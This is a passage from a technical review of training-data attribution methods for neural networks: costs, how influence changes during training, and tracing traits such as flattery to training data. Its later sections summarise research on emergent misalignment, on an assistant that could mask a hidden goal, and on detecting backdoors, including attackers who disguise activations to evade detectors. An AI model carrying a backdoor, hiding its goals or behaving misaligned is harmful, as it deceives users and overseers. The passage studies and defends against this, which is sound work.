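Compression can reduce accuracy. In another test, the researchers repeated short training runs with one sequence removed and compared the changes in loss with the attribution scores. For OLMo-3-7B, full EK-FAC took 3,444 seconds, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the actual changes. The compressed version took 126 seconds and had a correlation of 0.30. For GPT-2, compression did not reduce accuracy. The published comparisons did not include the BIF.

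### The cost of token scores

A single BIF run scores every pair of tokens, which Kreer and colleagues consider impractical with classical methods. The 418 sequences in the timing test contain about 62,000 predicted tokens. With a classical method, one backward pass for each token would be equivalent to about 125,000 forward passes, fewer than the BIF's 836,000. The harder problem is storing and comparing 62,000 gradients with billions of entries each. Compression would make this much easier but lose some accuracy. The BIF has a clearer advantage on long texts, because its number of forward passes stays the same while the number of backward passes grows with every token.

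Token scores from classical software cover the whole query at once, and they can also differ from the BIF's on the training side. The BIF measures the influence of one training token's loss. *dattri-LLM* instead splits a training text's score by the position at which the gradient reaches the weights, and in a transformer the gradient at one position also includes effects on the losses of later tokens.

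### Storing gradients for a whole corpus

With an index of stored gradients such as TrackStar's, a new query requires computing only one gradient and comparing it with the stored ones. Building the index takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training.

Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes to index their 365 million passages. That is about a quarter of a megabyte per passage, over a hundred times the size of the text. Reading the index at 10 gigabytes per second takes about two and a half hours, so it makes sense to process many queries together. For the 8-billion-parameter model, longer stored gradients were still improving the results, but a larger index would have needed too much memory.

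Two papers from 2026 reduce these costs. *LoRIF* (2026) approximates each layer's projected gradient by the product of two vectors, which cuts the data read from disk by a factor of about 40. It also approximates the curvature correction, and with both changes scoring was 30 times faster than with LoGra.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) keeps only the signs of the projected gradient's entries and one scale per layer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this takes 115.6 kilobytes per training example, compared with 62.4 gigabytes for the full gradient. The method also needs shared correction matrices of about 1 gigabyte per weight matrix, or nearly half a terabyte in total. An index of 365 million passages would still take about 42 terabytes.

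If the queries are known in advance, the Bergson library of Quirke and colleagues can work without an index by computing each training gradient, scoring it against all the queries and discarding it. This needs little storage and no compression, but new queries require another pass through the corpus.

Even with current tools, researchers often search only part of the data. Sindlinger and colleagues limited their search to 5 million sentences because scoring the full corpus would have taken too much computation. With 2,000 draws, the BIF would need 10 billion forward passes to score the same number of sentences.

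### Choosing a method for the job

Quirke and colleagues recommend using whichever method within the budget comes closest to differentiating through the whole training run. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole run, had an LDS of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC. But MAGIC requires control of the training run and much more computation. In the *dattri-LLM* tests, it took 1,265 seconds for 64 queries on GPT-2, compared with 17 seconds for full EK-FAC, and ran out of memory on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

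| Job | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most accurate scores for a small fine-tuning run | MAGIC | It follows the effect of each example through training |
| Answer many queries about a moderate number of examples | EK-FAC | One fit serves all the queries |
| Search a whole corpus repeatedly | TrackStar or another gradient index | Each training gradient is computed only once |
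| Search a whole corpus for a fixed set of queries | Gradient scores computed in one pass | No index is needed |
| Compare every pair of tokens in a few hundred texts | Local BIF | One run gives all the token scores |
| Study weights in layers that EK-FAC does not support | Local BIF or GradSim | Both work with any differentiable network |

These methods can also work together. A gradient index could first select a few hundred passages from a corpus, and the BIF could then show which of their tokens matter for the query. The second step would take about as much computation as the Pythia timing test, but it could not find any passage that the index had missed.

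## How influence changes during training

The scores discussed so far describe finished networks, but the covariance formula also applies to any checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved during training. Lee and colleagues used this to study how the influence of one example on another changes as a network learns.

### Influence at an unfinished checkpoint

To measure influence at training step t, one centres the local posterior on the checkpoint wₜ instead of the final parameters ŵ. At an early checkpoint, the network has not yet been trained on most of its data. Lee and colleagues give an unseen example a data weight of 0 and take the derivative there instead of at 1. This still gives a negative covariance, but over a posterior that leaves the example out. In a large corpus, one example barely changes the posterior, so the same draws can serve for seen and unseen examples. For an unseen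 example, the score estimates the effect of introducing it at step t, so a high score at step 1,000 for a text used at step 90,000 doesn't mean that the text ever had that effect.

The training loss still slopes downwards at an unfinished checkpoint, so the sampler's first steps continue the training. This is another source of the drift that makes unrelated examples look helpful to one another. Lee and colleagues used no burn-in in their main language-model runs, meaning they did not discard the early samples.

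Comparing the size of scores across checkpoints is also risky, because the local posterior changes with the checkpoint. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* therefore compares scores only within a checkpoint. At each stage of fine-tuning, it uses the same draws to score the original and rewritten answers to the same questions, then checks whether the difference persists. A change of sign is easier to interpret than a change of size, and a control group measured at the same checkpoint makes either more convincing.

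### Two competing solutions

Lee and colleagues predict from singular learning theory that influence can change abruptly. Suppose that the posterior is concentrated around two solutions, a simple one, U, and a more complex one, V, that fits the data better. To leading order, the log odds of V over U after n examples are

n(L̄_U − L̄_V) − (λ_V − λ_U) log n,

where L̄ is a solution's mean loss and λ its local learning coefficient. If V has a mean loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 20, U is more probable at first. The two are equally probable at about 19,800 examples, and V's share of the posterior rises from 1% to 99% over only about 1,000 examples around that point.

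During this transition, the covariance between the losses on examples i and j has two parts. One is the average of the covariances within U and within V. The other arises because the average losses differ between the solutions. Let π_U and π_V be the solutions' shares of the posterior, and let Dᵢ be the average loss on example i in U minus its average loss in V. In U, the average loss on i is π_V Dᵢ above its overall average, and in V it is π_U Dᵢ below. The same holds for j, so the covariance between the two pairs of averages is

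π_U(π_V Dᵢ)(π_V Dⱼ) + π_V(π_U Dᵢ)(π_U Dⱼ) = **π_U π_V Dᵢ Dⱼ**,

because π_U + π_V = 1. This is the law of total covariance applied to two groups. The extra term is largest when the posterior is evenly split, and it is largest for the examples on which the solutions disagree most.

Suppose the covariance within each solution is −0.02, so example i harms j in both, and moving from U to V lowers the average loss on each example by 0.4. Then Dᵢ Dⱼ is 0.16.

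| Share of posterior in V | Covariance within solutions | Covariance between solutions | Influence of i on j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.0200 | 0 | +0.0200 (harms) |
| 10% | −0.0200 | +0.0144 | +0.0056 (harms) |
| 50% | −0.0200 | +0.0400 | −0.0200 (helps) |
| 90% | −0.0200 | +0.0144 | +0.0056 (harms) |
| 100% | −0.0200 | 0 | +0.0200 (harms) |

The example helps only in the middle of the transition, when giving it more weight shifts the posterior towards V, where both losses are lower. Influence could also change sign permanently if the covariances within U and V had different signs.

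### Whether a local sampler can see the second solution

The derivation uses the whole posterior, but the experiments sample near one checkpoint. The localization penalty lowers V's log odds by γ/2 times the squared distance between U and V, so a sampler centred on U can include V only if V is close enough.

This penalty can be very large. If each of the 14 million weights of Pythia-14M differed by only 0.001 between the solutions, the squared distance would be 14. With γ = 500, the weakest localization that Lee and colleagues used for this model, the penalty would lower the log odds by 3,500. Two solutions with equal shares of the full posterior would then have shares of practically 1 and 0 in the local posterior. The chains also ran for only 200 steps, so they had little time to cross any barrier between solutions.

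If the sampler stays in U, its estimate omits the term π_U π_V Dᵢ Dⱼ. The measured influence can still change sign when training moves from U to V, because later checkpoints have a different covariance. But the formula no longer explains a peak in the middle of the transition.

*Patterning* avoids this problem by sampling around the two solutions separately. The researchers trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested parentheses. The training data also fitted a simpler counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. They measured how each training string affected the learning coefficient of networks that had learned one rule or the other. When they added strings expected to make the nesting rule more complex, all 100 retrained networks learned the counting rule. Adding strings chosen to favour nesting raised average accuracy from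 0.31 to 0.50 on strings that the two rules classify differently. These strings were meant to make the counting rule more complex, but they mainly made the nesting rule simpler.

Competition between solutions can therefore help predict what networks learn, even if no single chain visits both. A local sampler is better suited to gradual transitions, in which the intermediate states lie close together. Lee and colleagues' toy experiment has such a transition.

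### Eight objects in a hierarchy

Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The objects form a hierarchy. All eight are living things, four are animals and four are plants, and the animals are either mammals or birds. Each object also has a unique feature. The network learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

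They measured the BIF of "dog" on the other objects throughout training and compared it with leave-one-out retraining. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, then hindered it while it was learning to separate mammals from birds. The retrained networks showed a similar pattern, as did a formula that Lee and colleagues derived for this type of network.

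A short calculation with gradients reproduces the sign changes. Let the loss be half the squared error. For two different objects, the inner product of their loss gradients is then

(rᵢ · rⱼ)(hᵢ · hⱼ),

where r is an object's remaining error, the correct features minus the predicted ones, and h is its representation in the hidden layer. Its negative is the GradSim influence, which gives the effect of one small extra training step. After the network has learned only what all eight objects share, it predicts the same average features for dogs and pines. Their remaining errors then point in opposite directions, so a step that corrects the dog makes the pine worse.

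The influences below were derived assuming that each feature is 0 or 1, that the initial weights are small and balanced, and that the network finishes learning each level before starting the next.

| Finest distinction learned so far | Dog on pine | Dog on sparrow | Dog on cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only shared features | +0.42 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Animals from plants | 0 | +0.61 | −0.20 |
| Mammals from birds | 0 | 0 | +0.62 |
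| Dogs from cats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dog is most harmful to each object when the network is about to learn to tell the two apart. Lee and colleagues also report peaks in influence when the network begins to learn a new distinction. The two-solution formula would put the peak at an even split between the solutions, so the gradients explain the timing more directly.

Two details of the experiment support this simpler explanation. First, Lee and colleagues showed results for the sampler settings that correlated best with leave-one-out retraining. Strong localization, which brings the BIF closer to GradSim, generally gave the best match. Second, in the algorithm as printed, the chosen settings imply a damping of 5 on the total loss. The finished network's steepest curvature is about 7.7 with the loss used here, so the steepest direction still receives about two fifths of the weight of a flat one.

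They also found similar changes with damped classical influence, using both the Hessian and its Gauss–Newton approximation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that influence changes during training, but it doesn't show that measuring the change requires a Bayesian method.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time and added up the resulting changes in the losses on the other objects. Removing it around epoch 3,000 most harmed the network's learning of the cat, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. Both times matched extremes of the influence curve, and the critical time for the sparrow came earlier. But the test measured losses only while the dog was missing. The network has enough capacity to learn all eight objects exactly, so these effects may disappear by the end of training.

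### Brackets and repeated patterns in Pythia

Lee and colleagues next applied the method to Pythia-14M. They sorted tokens into classes adapted from Baker and colleagues, such as word endings, formatting, and left and right delimiters (mostly brackets). One class, induction patterns, contains tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text. Baker and colleagues had counted only pairs in which the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time, which excludes common phrases.

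At each of several published checkpoints, they computed posterior correlations between tokens in 600 short sequences and averaged them over pairs of token classes. They left out pairs of identical tokens because these could dominate the averages. They show results for the settings whose scores best predicted a token's class, but the overall pattern changed little with other settings.

Very early in training, learning from left delimiters improved the network's performance on right delimiters, and vice versa. This effect soon became harmful, and increasingly so as the network learned to distinguish the two classes. This resembles the toy model, in which learning from one example improves performance on another while the network learns what they share, and worsens it while the network learns how they differ.

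The class averages hide differences between types of delimiter. When Lee and colleagues separated the types, they found that opening and closing brackets of the same type came to help each other for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses.

Influence among induction patterns began to strengthen after about 128 steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then weakened. Earlier work on the Pythia models found a similar rise and fall in the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes induction heads, the main components of this circuit, and uses EK-FAC to trace parts of a network to training data.

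The published checkpoints were too far apart to show when the heads formed, so Lee and colleagues trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. Different sequences had no tokens in common, so shared tokens could not produce correlations between them. They computed the sampler's gradients on ordinary text and used the random sequences only to measure losses.

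The correlation between repeated tokens in different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. Correlations involving tokens from the first halves stayed low. This is evidence against general drift during sampling as the cause of the rise, because drift should also affect the tokens in the first halves.

The induction score, which measures how strongly an attention head continues repeated patterns, began to rise slightly before the correlation did. This order makes sense if the correlation depends on heads that already exist. Once all the repeated tokens rely on the same heads, a random change to those heads raises or lowers the losses on all those tokens together. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the tokens rely on the same parts of the model, but it doesn't show which training examples caused the heads to form.

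### Adding weight at different times

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of timing directly by training a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on induction patterns by four during different 500-step windows. They describe five runs but list six windows, starting every 1,000 steps from 0 to 5,000. All the runs used the same initial weights and data order.

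| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed or unstable formation |
| 2,000–2,500 | Similar growth to the control, but a longer-lasting peak |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Faster formation, with a rapid rise during the window |

Induction heads appeared at about step 7,000 in the control run and as early as step 5,000 in the accelerated runs. The effect of extra weight broadly followed the BIF measured in the control run. Extra weight delayed learning when induction patterns had a more positive influence on one another, and accelerated it when that influence was falling quickly.

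These runs are causal evidence that timing matters, because they differed only in when the extra weight applied. They are weaker evidence that the BIF identifies the right time, because the later windows, which had more negative influence, were also closer to when heads would have formed anyway. Ranking the windows by date alone would predict much the same results. Lee and colleagues describe one run per window and no control with extra weight on random tokens. Without such a control, part of the early harm could have come from the sudden change in the loss rather than from the induction patterns.

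*Patterning* complicates the claim that early weight is harmful. Its experiments used a similar 3-million-parameter transformer and kept the changed weight of the chosen tokens fixed throughout training, with four runs for each setting. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made induction heads form sooner, and a weight of zero almost entirely prevented them. Networks with the highest weight often had three induction heads, while unmodified networks usually had one.

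Both results can be correct, because the benefit of extra weight later in training may outweigh the early harm. The studies also chose their tokens differently, with Lee and colleagues using the definition of an induction pattern and *Patterning* using the tokens' susceptibilities. Comparing a run that gives the same tokens extra weight from step 0 onwards with one that does so from step 3,000 onwards would show whether the early extra weight causes a lasting delay.

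### Adding up influence along the training run

Other methods add up an example's effects throughout training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which credits each example with the fall in the query loss whenever training uses that example. If each step uses a single example, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in the query loss over training. A positive TracIn score means the example helps, the opposite of the convention used here.

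Measuring the query loss at every step is impractical, so TracIn usually adds up gradient inner products at saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoints also affects what TracIn finds. When Garima and colleagues used it to look for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, it found relatively more deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one. On a handwritten-digit task, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn score better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

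TracIn measures the immediate effect of each training step, but later steps can undo that effect. In a direction with curvature h, K further steps of size η shrink an early change in the parameters by a factor of about exp(−ηKh). After 100 steps of size 0.1, a change in a direction with curvature 1 shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size, while a change in a direction with curvature 0.01 keeps about 90% of its size. Early examples therefore leave their longest-lasting effects in nearly flat directions.

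Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, took this forgetting into account in a method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and uses saved checkpoints to estimate the average gradient and curvature in each. For one direction and two segments, the effect on the final parameters of giving an example more weight in the first segment is proportional to

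−exp(−ηK₂h₂) · [(1 − exp(−ηK₁h₁))/h₁] · g₁,

where g₁ is the example's average gradient in that segment. The bracketed part describes the change that builds up during the first segment, and the first factor describes how much of it survives the second.

The bracketed part behaves much like 1/(h₁ + λ), with λ = 1/(ηK₁). With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore approximately a damped influence function, but the length of training, not the analyst, determines the damping. Computing the curvature and gradients at six checkpoints takes about six times as much work as at one.

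Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE had the largest advantages where the classical assumptions fail. When they stopped training after three epochs on partly corrupted data, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining best, and TracIn did better than EK-FAC. SOURCE also did well at estimating how the first data set affected the final behaviour of networks trained on one data set and then another.

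Lee and colleagues worry that adding up influence across training can hide important effects, because an example may help at one stage and harm at another. In the toy calculation above, the dog's influences on the cat are −0.54, −0.20 and +0.62. If each stage counted equally, they would add up to only −0.12, although the dog mattered at every stage. Opposing effects also occur in language models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that few examples pushed a model away from its final parameters before about step 70,000, but 8% to 10% did so near the end. This measure covers the parameters as a whole, so it doesn't show how often influence on a particular query changes sign.

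Cancellation is a problem for someone who wants to know when an example mattered, because that requires the separate contributions. The total is still the right measure of how the final model would differ without the example, provided that it accounts for forgetting, because opposing effects do cancel in the final model. Lee and colleagues accept that a total may correctly measure an example's cumulative effect.

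TracIn and SOURCE can also provide these contributions, since both calculate them before adding them up. SOURCE estimates how data used in one stage affected the final network, while the BIF at a checkpoint estimates how networks near that checkpoint would respond to a change in a training example's weight. In the induction experiment, a BIF score from step 500 could therefore correctly describe the network at that step and still fail to predict whether induction heads form at step 7,000. Lee and colleagues did not run SOURCE on that experiment, so it remains unclear whether sampling predicts the effects of timing better than gradients saved during training do.

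## Tracing learned dispositions to training data

A disposition is a stable tendency a model shows across many inputs, such as flattering its users or giving harmful advice. Developers shape dispositions mainly by choosing training data, including sample answers to imitate and human judgements of which of two answers is better. This control is indirect, because networks that fit the same data equally well can behave differently on new inputs. *Patterning in Practice* describes this as a key obstacle to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It cites *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 paper by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, whose subtitle states that alignment requires understanding how data shapes structure and generalisation. Kreer and colleagues place the BIF in the same research programme.

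If the BIF can trace learned dispositions to training data, a developer whose assistant flatters people should be able to find the training examples behind the habit and correct it by changing them. This requires an observable that measures the habit, a posterior that represents the training the assistant received, influence scores accurate enough to act on, and retraining to confirm those scores. There is some evidence on each requirement, but much of it comes from other attribution methods.

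### What to measure

Kreer and colleagues tried a simple observable, the loss on an answer that describes the disposition. In their example, a user asks "What is your objective function?", and an assistant replies that it wants to help people, that it maximises an expected utility based on how helpful and accurate it is, and that it has no ulterior motives. For Pythia-2.8B, neither the BIF nor EK-FAC gave its top scores to obviously relevant passages.

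A larger model and more than 400 candidate passages might improve the ranking, but the observable would still be the probability of a reply that an assistant with a hidden goal could also give. The passages that make this reply more likely therefore need not be the ones that make an assistant helpful. Pythia-2.8B was also trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant, so the probability it gives the reply reflects how well it predicts such dialogues.

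The loss on a single answer also depends on the answer's topic and wording. *Concept Influence* gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions. In reply to a question about revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The researchers grouped the training examples by theme and measured each group's influence on this reply. With the usual loss-based observable, the most influential themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

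A different observable gave more relevant themes, such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. At each layer, a network represents a text as a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and some directions in this space track a trait such as "evil". If a(x; w) is the activation vector for an input x, and v is such a direction, the concept-based observable is

f(w) = v · a(x; w).

Its gradient replaces the gradient of the query loss in the classical formula, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

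The BIF could use this observable without computing its gradient, because the sampler would only have to record f at each draw. However, the direction v comes from the trained network, so it may no longer track the trait in a sampled network far from ŵ.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured the behaviour itself in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad career advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They asked a fine-tuned model 44 questions, generated ten answers to each, and had another language model score how well each answer agreed with human values.

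Let p(y; w) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and s(y) the score of that answer. The expected score on a question is J(w) = Σ p(y; w)s(y), summed over all possible answers. Since ∇p = p∇log p, the gradient of J is the average of s(y)∇log p(y; w) over the model's own answers. With K sampled answers, one can estimate its direction by

(1/K) Σ (sₖ − s̄) ∇log p(yₖ; w),

where s̄ is the average score for that question. Subtracting s̄ removes much of what good and bad answers have in common, such as being advice in English.

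The same weights would work for the BIF. Covariance is linear, so the BIF on this observable is a weighted sum of the BIFs on the losses of the 440 answers. However, the weighted losses match the expected score only near ŵ, because a network further away would write different answers. Generating 440 new answers at each of 2,000 draws would require the judge to score 880,000 answers.

### Which training the posterior represents

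The local posterior as defined so far contains only one training loss, but developers usually train an assistant in stages. They pretrain it on a huge corpus, then fine-tune it on sample answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. If the sampler uses only the pretraining loss, it pulls the assistant back towards its state before fine-tuning. If it uses only the fine-tuning loss, only the localization penalty preserves what the model learned in pretraining. A pretraining passage's score then estimates the effect of adding the passage to the fine-tuning data, not the effect it had during pretraining.

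Reinforcement learning is harder to represent. The model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers change as the model learns, so there is no fixed list of examples whose losses the sampler could record.

One possible solution is to attribute behaviour to prompts. Define the loss on prompt i as minus its expected reward,

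ℓᵢ(w) = −E[r(xᵢ, y)],

where y is an answer that the model with parameters w writes to prompt xᵢ. Giving each prompt a data weight then produces the same kind of weighted sum as before, and the covariance formula still holds. The sampler would have to estimate every expected reward from new answers at each draw. If the estimation errors for different prompts are independent, they average out of the covariance but make it noisier. The result would identify the prompts that encouraged a behaviour, but not the answers that earned the reward.

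Another option is to study the reward model, which often supplies the rewards and does learn from fixed data. Each training example is a pair of answers with a label for the better one. If r₊ and r₋ are the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, the loss on the pair is −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This loss is the negative log probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice, so the Bayesian derivation applies directly. *Patterning in Practice* studies the reward model and suggests that future work could use the behaviour of the assistant trained with it as an observable.

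Even with the right loss, the sampled networks may not share the disposition under study. In the experiments of Ji and colleagues, sampled networks that stayed close enough to Pythia-1B to preserve its predictions barely responded to the training loss. A disposition may survive larger shifts than exact predictions do, and testing some of the sampled networks for the disposition is an easy way to check. If an assistant flatters people but the sampled networks mostly write nonsense, we can learn little about flattery from their covariances.

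### Removing data that causes emergent misalignment

Paulo and colleagues tested their scores by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, ranked the examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them, and fine-tuned the model again with 12 combinations of random seed and data order. They compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful text is.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
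|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

The scores therefore contain information that a general measure of harmfulness misses. They also distinguish examples in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten groups by influence and trained on one group at a time, groups with higher scores generally produced more misalignment. The top group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than random examples, and the bottom group about 20 points less.

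GradSim, computed from compressed and normalised gradients, did almost as well as EK-FAC. This suggests that filtering a small fine-tuning set doesn't require modelling curvature accurately. Any test of the BIF on the same task therefore needs GradSim as a baseline.

The scores partly measure how well an example teaches the model to give bad advice in general. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced misalignment on career questions, from about 95% to just under 80%. Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what else made an example influential. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher scores, but selecting examples for these qualities had weaker effects than selecting them by influence.

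To test its scores, *Concept Influence* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four data sets, each with equal numbers of normal and misaligned examples, and measured two traits, "evil" and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Filtering by the concept-based observable changed the traits more reliably than filtering by the loss-based one. However, the scores that best separate good examples from bad do not always have the largest effect when used for filtering. In a similar mixture, Paulo and colleagues found that WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly and EK-FAC less well, yet removing examples by EK-FAC score changed misalignment at least as much as removing them with WildGuard.

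*Concept Influence* also used real conversations from the public OpenAssistant collection. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The best filter measured how strongly each example activated the direction v. Training on the 5% of examples that this filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

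This filter doesn't estimate influence, and it ran about 20 times faster than the influence functions. But it sometimes failed completely when the misaligned examples were wrong answers to maths problems, which don't look evil. Influence methods are most useful in such cases, where the harmful effect of an example isn't visible in its content.

### Working backwards from a desired change

The method in *Patterning* reverses the usual calculation by finding the smallest change in the data weights that should produce a desired change in the observables. It uses susceptibilities, which are BIFs with the average over all training examples subtracted. Each susceptibility estimates the effect of moving weight from the other examples onto one example.

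Let χ be a matrix of susceptibilities with one row per observable and one column per training example. Apart from a constant factor, changing the data weights by s changes the observables by χs. There are far more examples than observables, so many choices of s produce the same desired change d. If no observable's row is a combination of the others, the smallest choice is

**s = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹d.**

Suppose a reward model does well when the better answer is longer ("Easy" comparisons) and badly when the better answer is shorter ("Hard" comparisons). To make it rely less on length, one could aim to raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1. With three training pairs, the formula might give these results.

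| Training pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| B | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Training on pair A makes the model prefer length, so the pair's weight falls. Pair B has the opposite effect, so its weight rises. Pair C helps equally with both kinds of comparison, so its weight stays the same.

The formula contains a matrix inverse, which the BIF was meant to avoid, but this matrix has only one row and one column per observable, so it is small enough to invert easily. If two observables respond almost identically to every example, however, the inverse greatly amplifies errors in the difference between them. *Patterning in Practice* recommends the common fix of adding a constant to the diagonal, but does not use it in its experiments.

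To control induction heads in the small transformers described earlier, *Patterning* targets the pattern of susceptibilities that separates these heads from the others. The formula then reduces to weighting each token by how strongly it contributes to that pattern. In the parentheses task, the observables are the learning coefficients of the two competing rules.

### A reward model that prefers long answers

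*Patterning in Practice* applied the same method to a disposition in a much larger network. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers, partly because the better answer in their training data is often the longer one. The researchers trained a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of answers. As observables, they used the losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark with Easy and Hard comparisons like those above and Normal ones in which both answers have the same style.

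To raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard ones, they computed new weights for the training pairs and retrained the model. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after, averaged over five seeds.

| Type of request | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
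| Harmful | 99.1 → 92.8 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless but alarming | 96.3 → 52.2 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

The style bias disappeared in chat, where the new model did equally well on Easy and Hard comparisons, but it did not change in code. For harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the bias reversed and the model favoured plainer answers. Accuracy over all three kinds of comparison fell slightly, from 66.9% to 66.4%.

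The researchers then looked for the cause of the large drop on harmless but alarming requests. A helpful answer to such a request is usually much longer than a refusal, so a change that penalised length could also penalise helpfulness. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole data set. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop in Easy accuracy on harmless but alarming requests shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 percentage points, and the overall gain on Hard comparisons remained.

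This study comes closest to meeting all four requirements. The researchers measured a real disposition, sampled with the loss used in training, changed the data, and confirmed both the main effect and one cause of a side effect. The 2,112 pairs explain what went wrong with the new weights, but not why the original model preferred long answers. The researchers found these pairs by forming a hypothesis about refusals and searching for matching examples, rather than by reading a list of the highest scores.

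The evaluation is also limited because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test. Accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0% on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, which the researchers had consulted when choosing the target. The changes to the training pairs' weights were also too large for a first-order theory to guarantee the result. About 5% of the weights became negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

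It's also unclear how much the sampling contributed. The settings, nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, imply a damping of about 167, more than in any of the BIF experiments discussed earlier. To first order, the scores could therefore be close to GradSim's. The researchers showed that weights based only on length worked much worse, but they didn't compare their weights with those from GradSim or EK-FAC.

### Detecting unusual behaviour

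A developer who doesn't know what to look for can't choose an observable in advance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* partly addresses this by using the local BIF to detect outputs that a network produces in an unusual way. The researchers tested it mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image.

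The method needs a set of trusted inputs on which the network behaves normally, but it doesn't need the training data. At each draw of the parameters, it records the losses on the trusted inputs and on a new input. The correct output for the new input is unknown, so the method computes that input's loss against the network's own prediction. It then averages the posterior correlations between the loss on the new input and the losses on the trusted ones. A low average means that the network's output on the new input depends on different parameters than its outputs on the trusted inputs, which suggests an anomaly.

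The theoretical argument uses the curvature of the loss on the trusted inputs. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on parameter directions in which that loss is nearly flat, while normal outputs depend on the steep directions. These directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, so they are perpendicular to each other. If the gradients of the normal and backdoored losses lie entirely in separate sets of directions, the two losses have zero covariance to first order. This holds for any amount of damping, since damping changes the weight of each direction but doesn't mix them.

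On images, the method averaged an effectiveness rating of 0.93 over seven attacks and four data sets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This rating rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean images. In language models, the method separated normal from backdoored inputs with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested. It worked even when the attacker had disguised the network's internal activity to defeat other detectors.

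The method detects odd behaviour well in these results, but it does not identify the source of that behaviour in the training data. To search for the source, one could use a flagged input as the query for an attribution method. The planted-image test by Tailor and colleagues shows that such a search can succeed when the responsible examples share a visible pattern. A disposition such as flattery is harder to detect than a backdoor. If an assistant flatters everyone, the trusted conversations contain flattery too, and a new flattering answer will correlate with them.

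### Traits that no single example causes

A disposition may not come from a small set of training examples. After Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential fifth of the bad advice, about 40% of the model's answers were still misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. No particular example was therefore necessary, even though the data set as a whole caused the behaviour.

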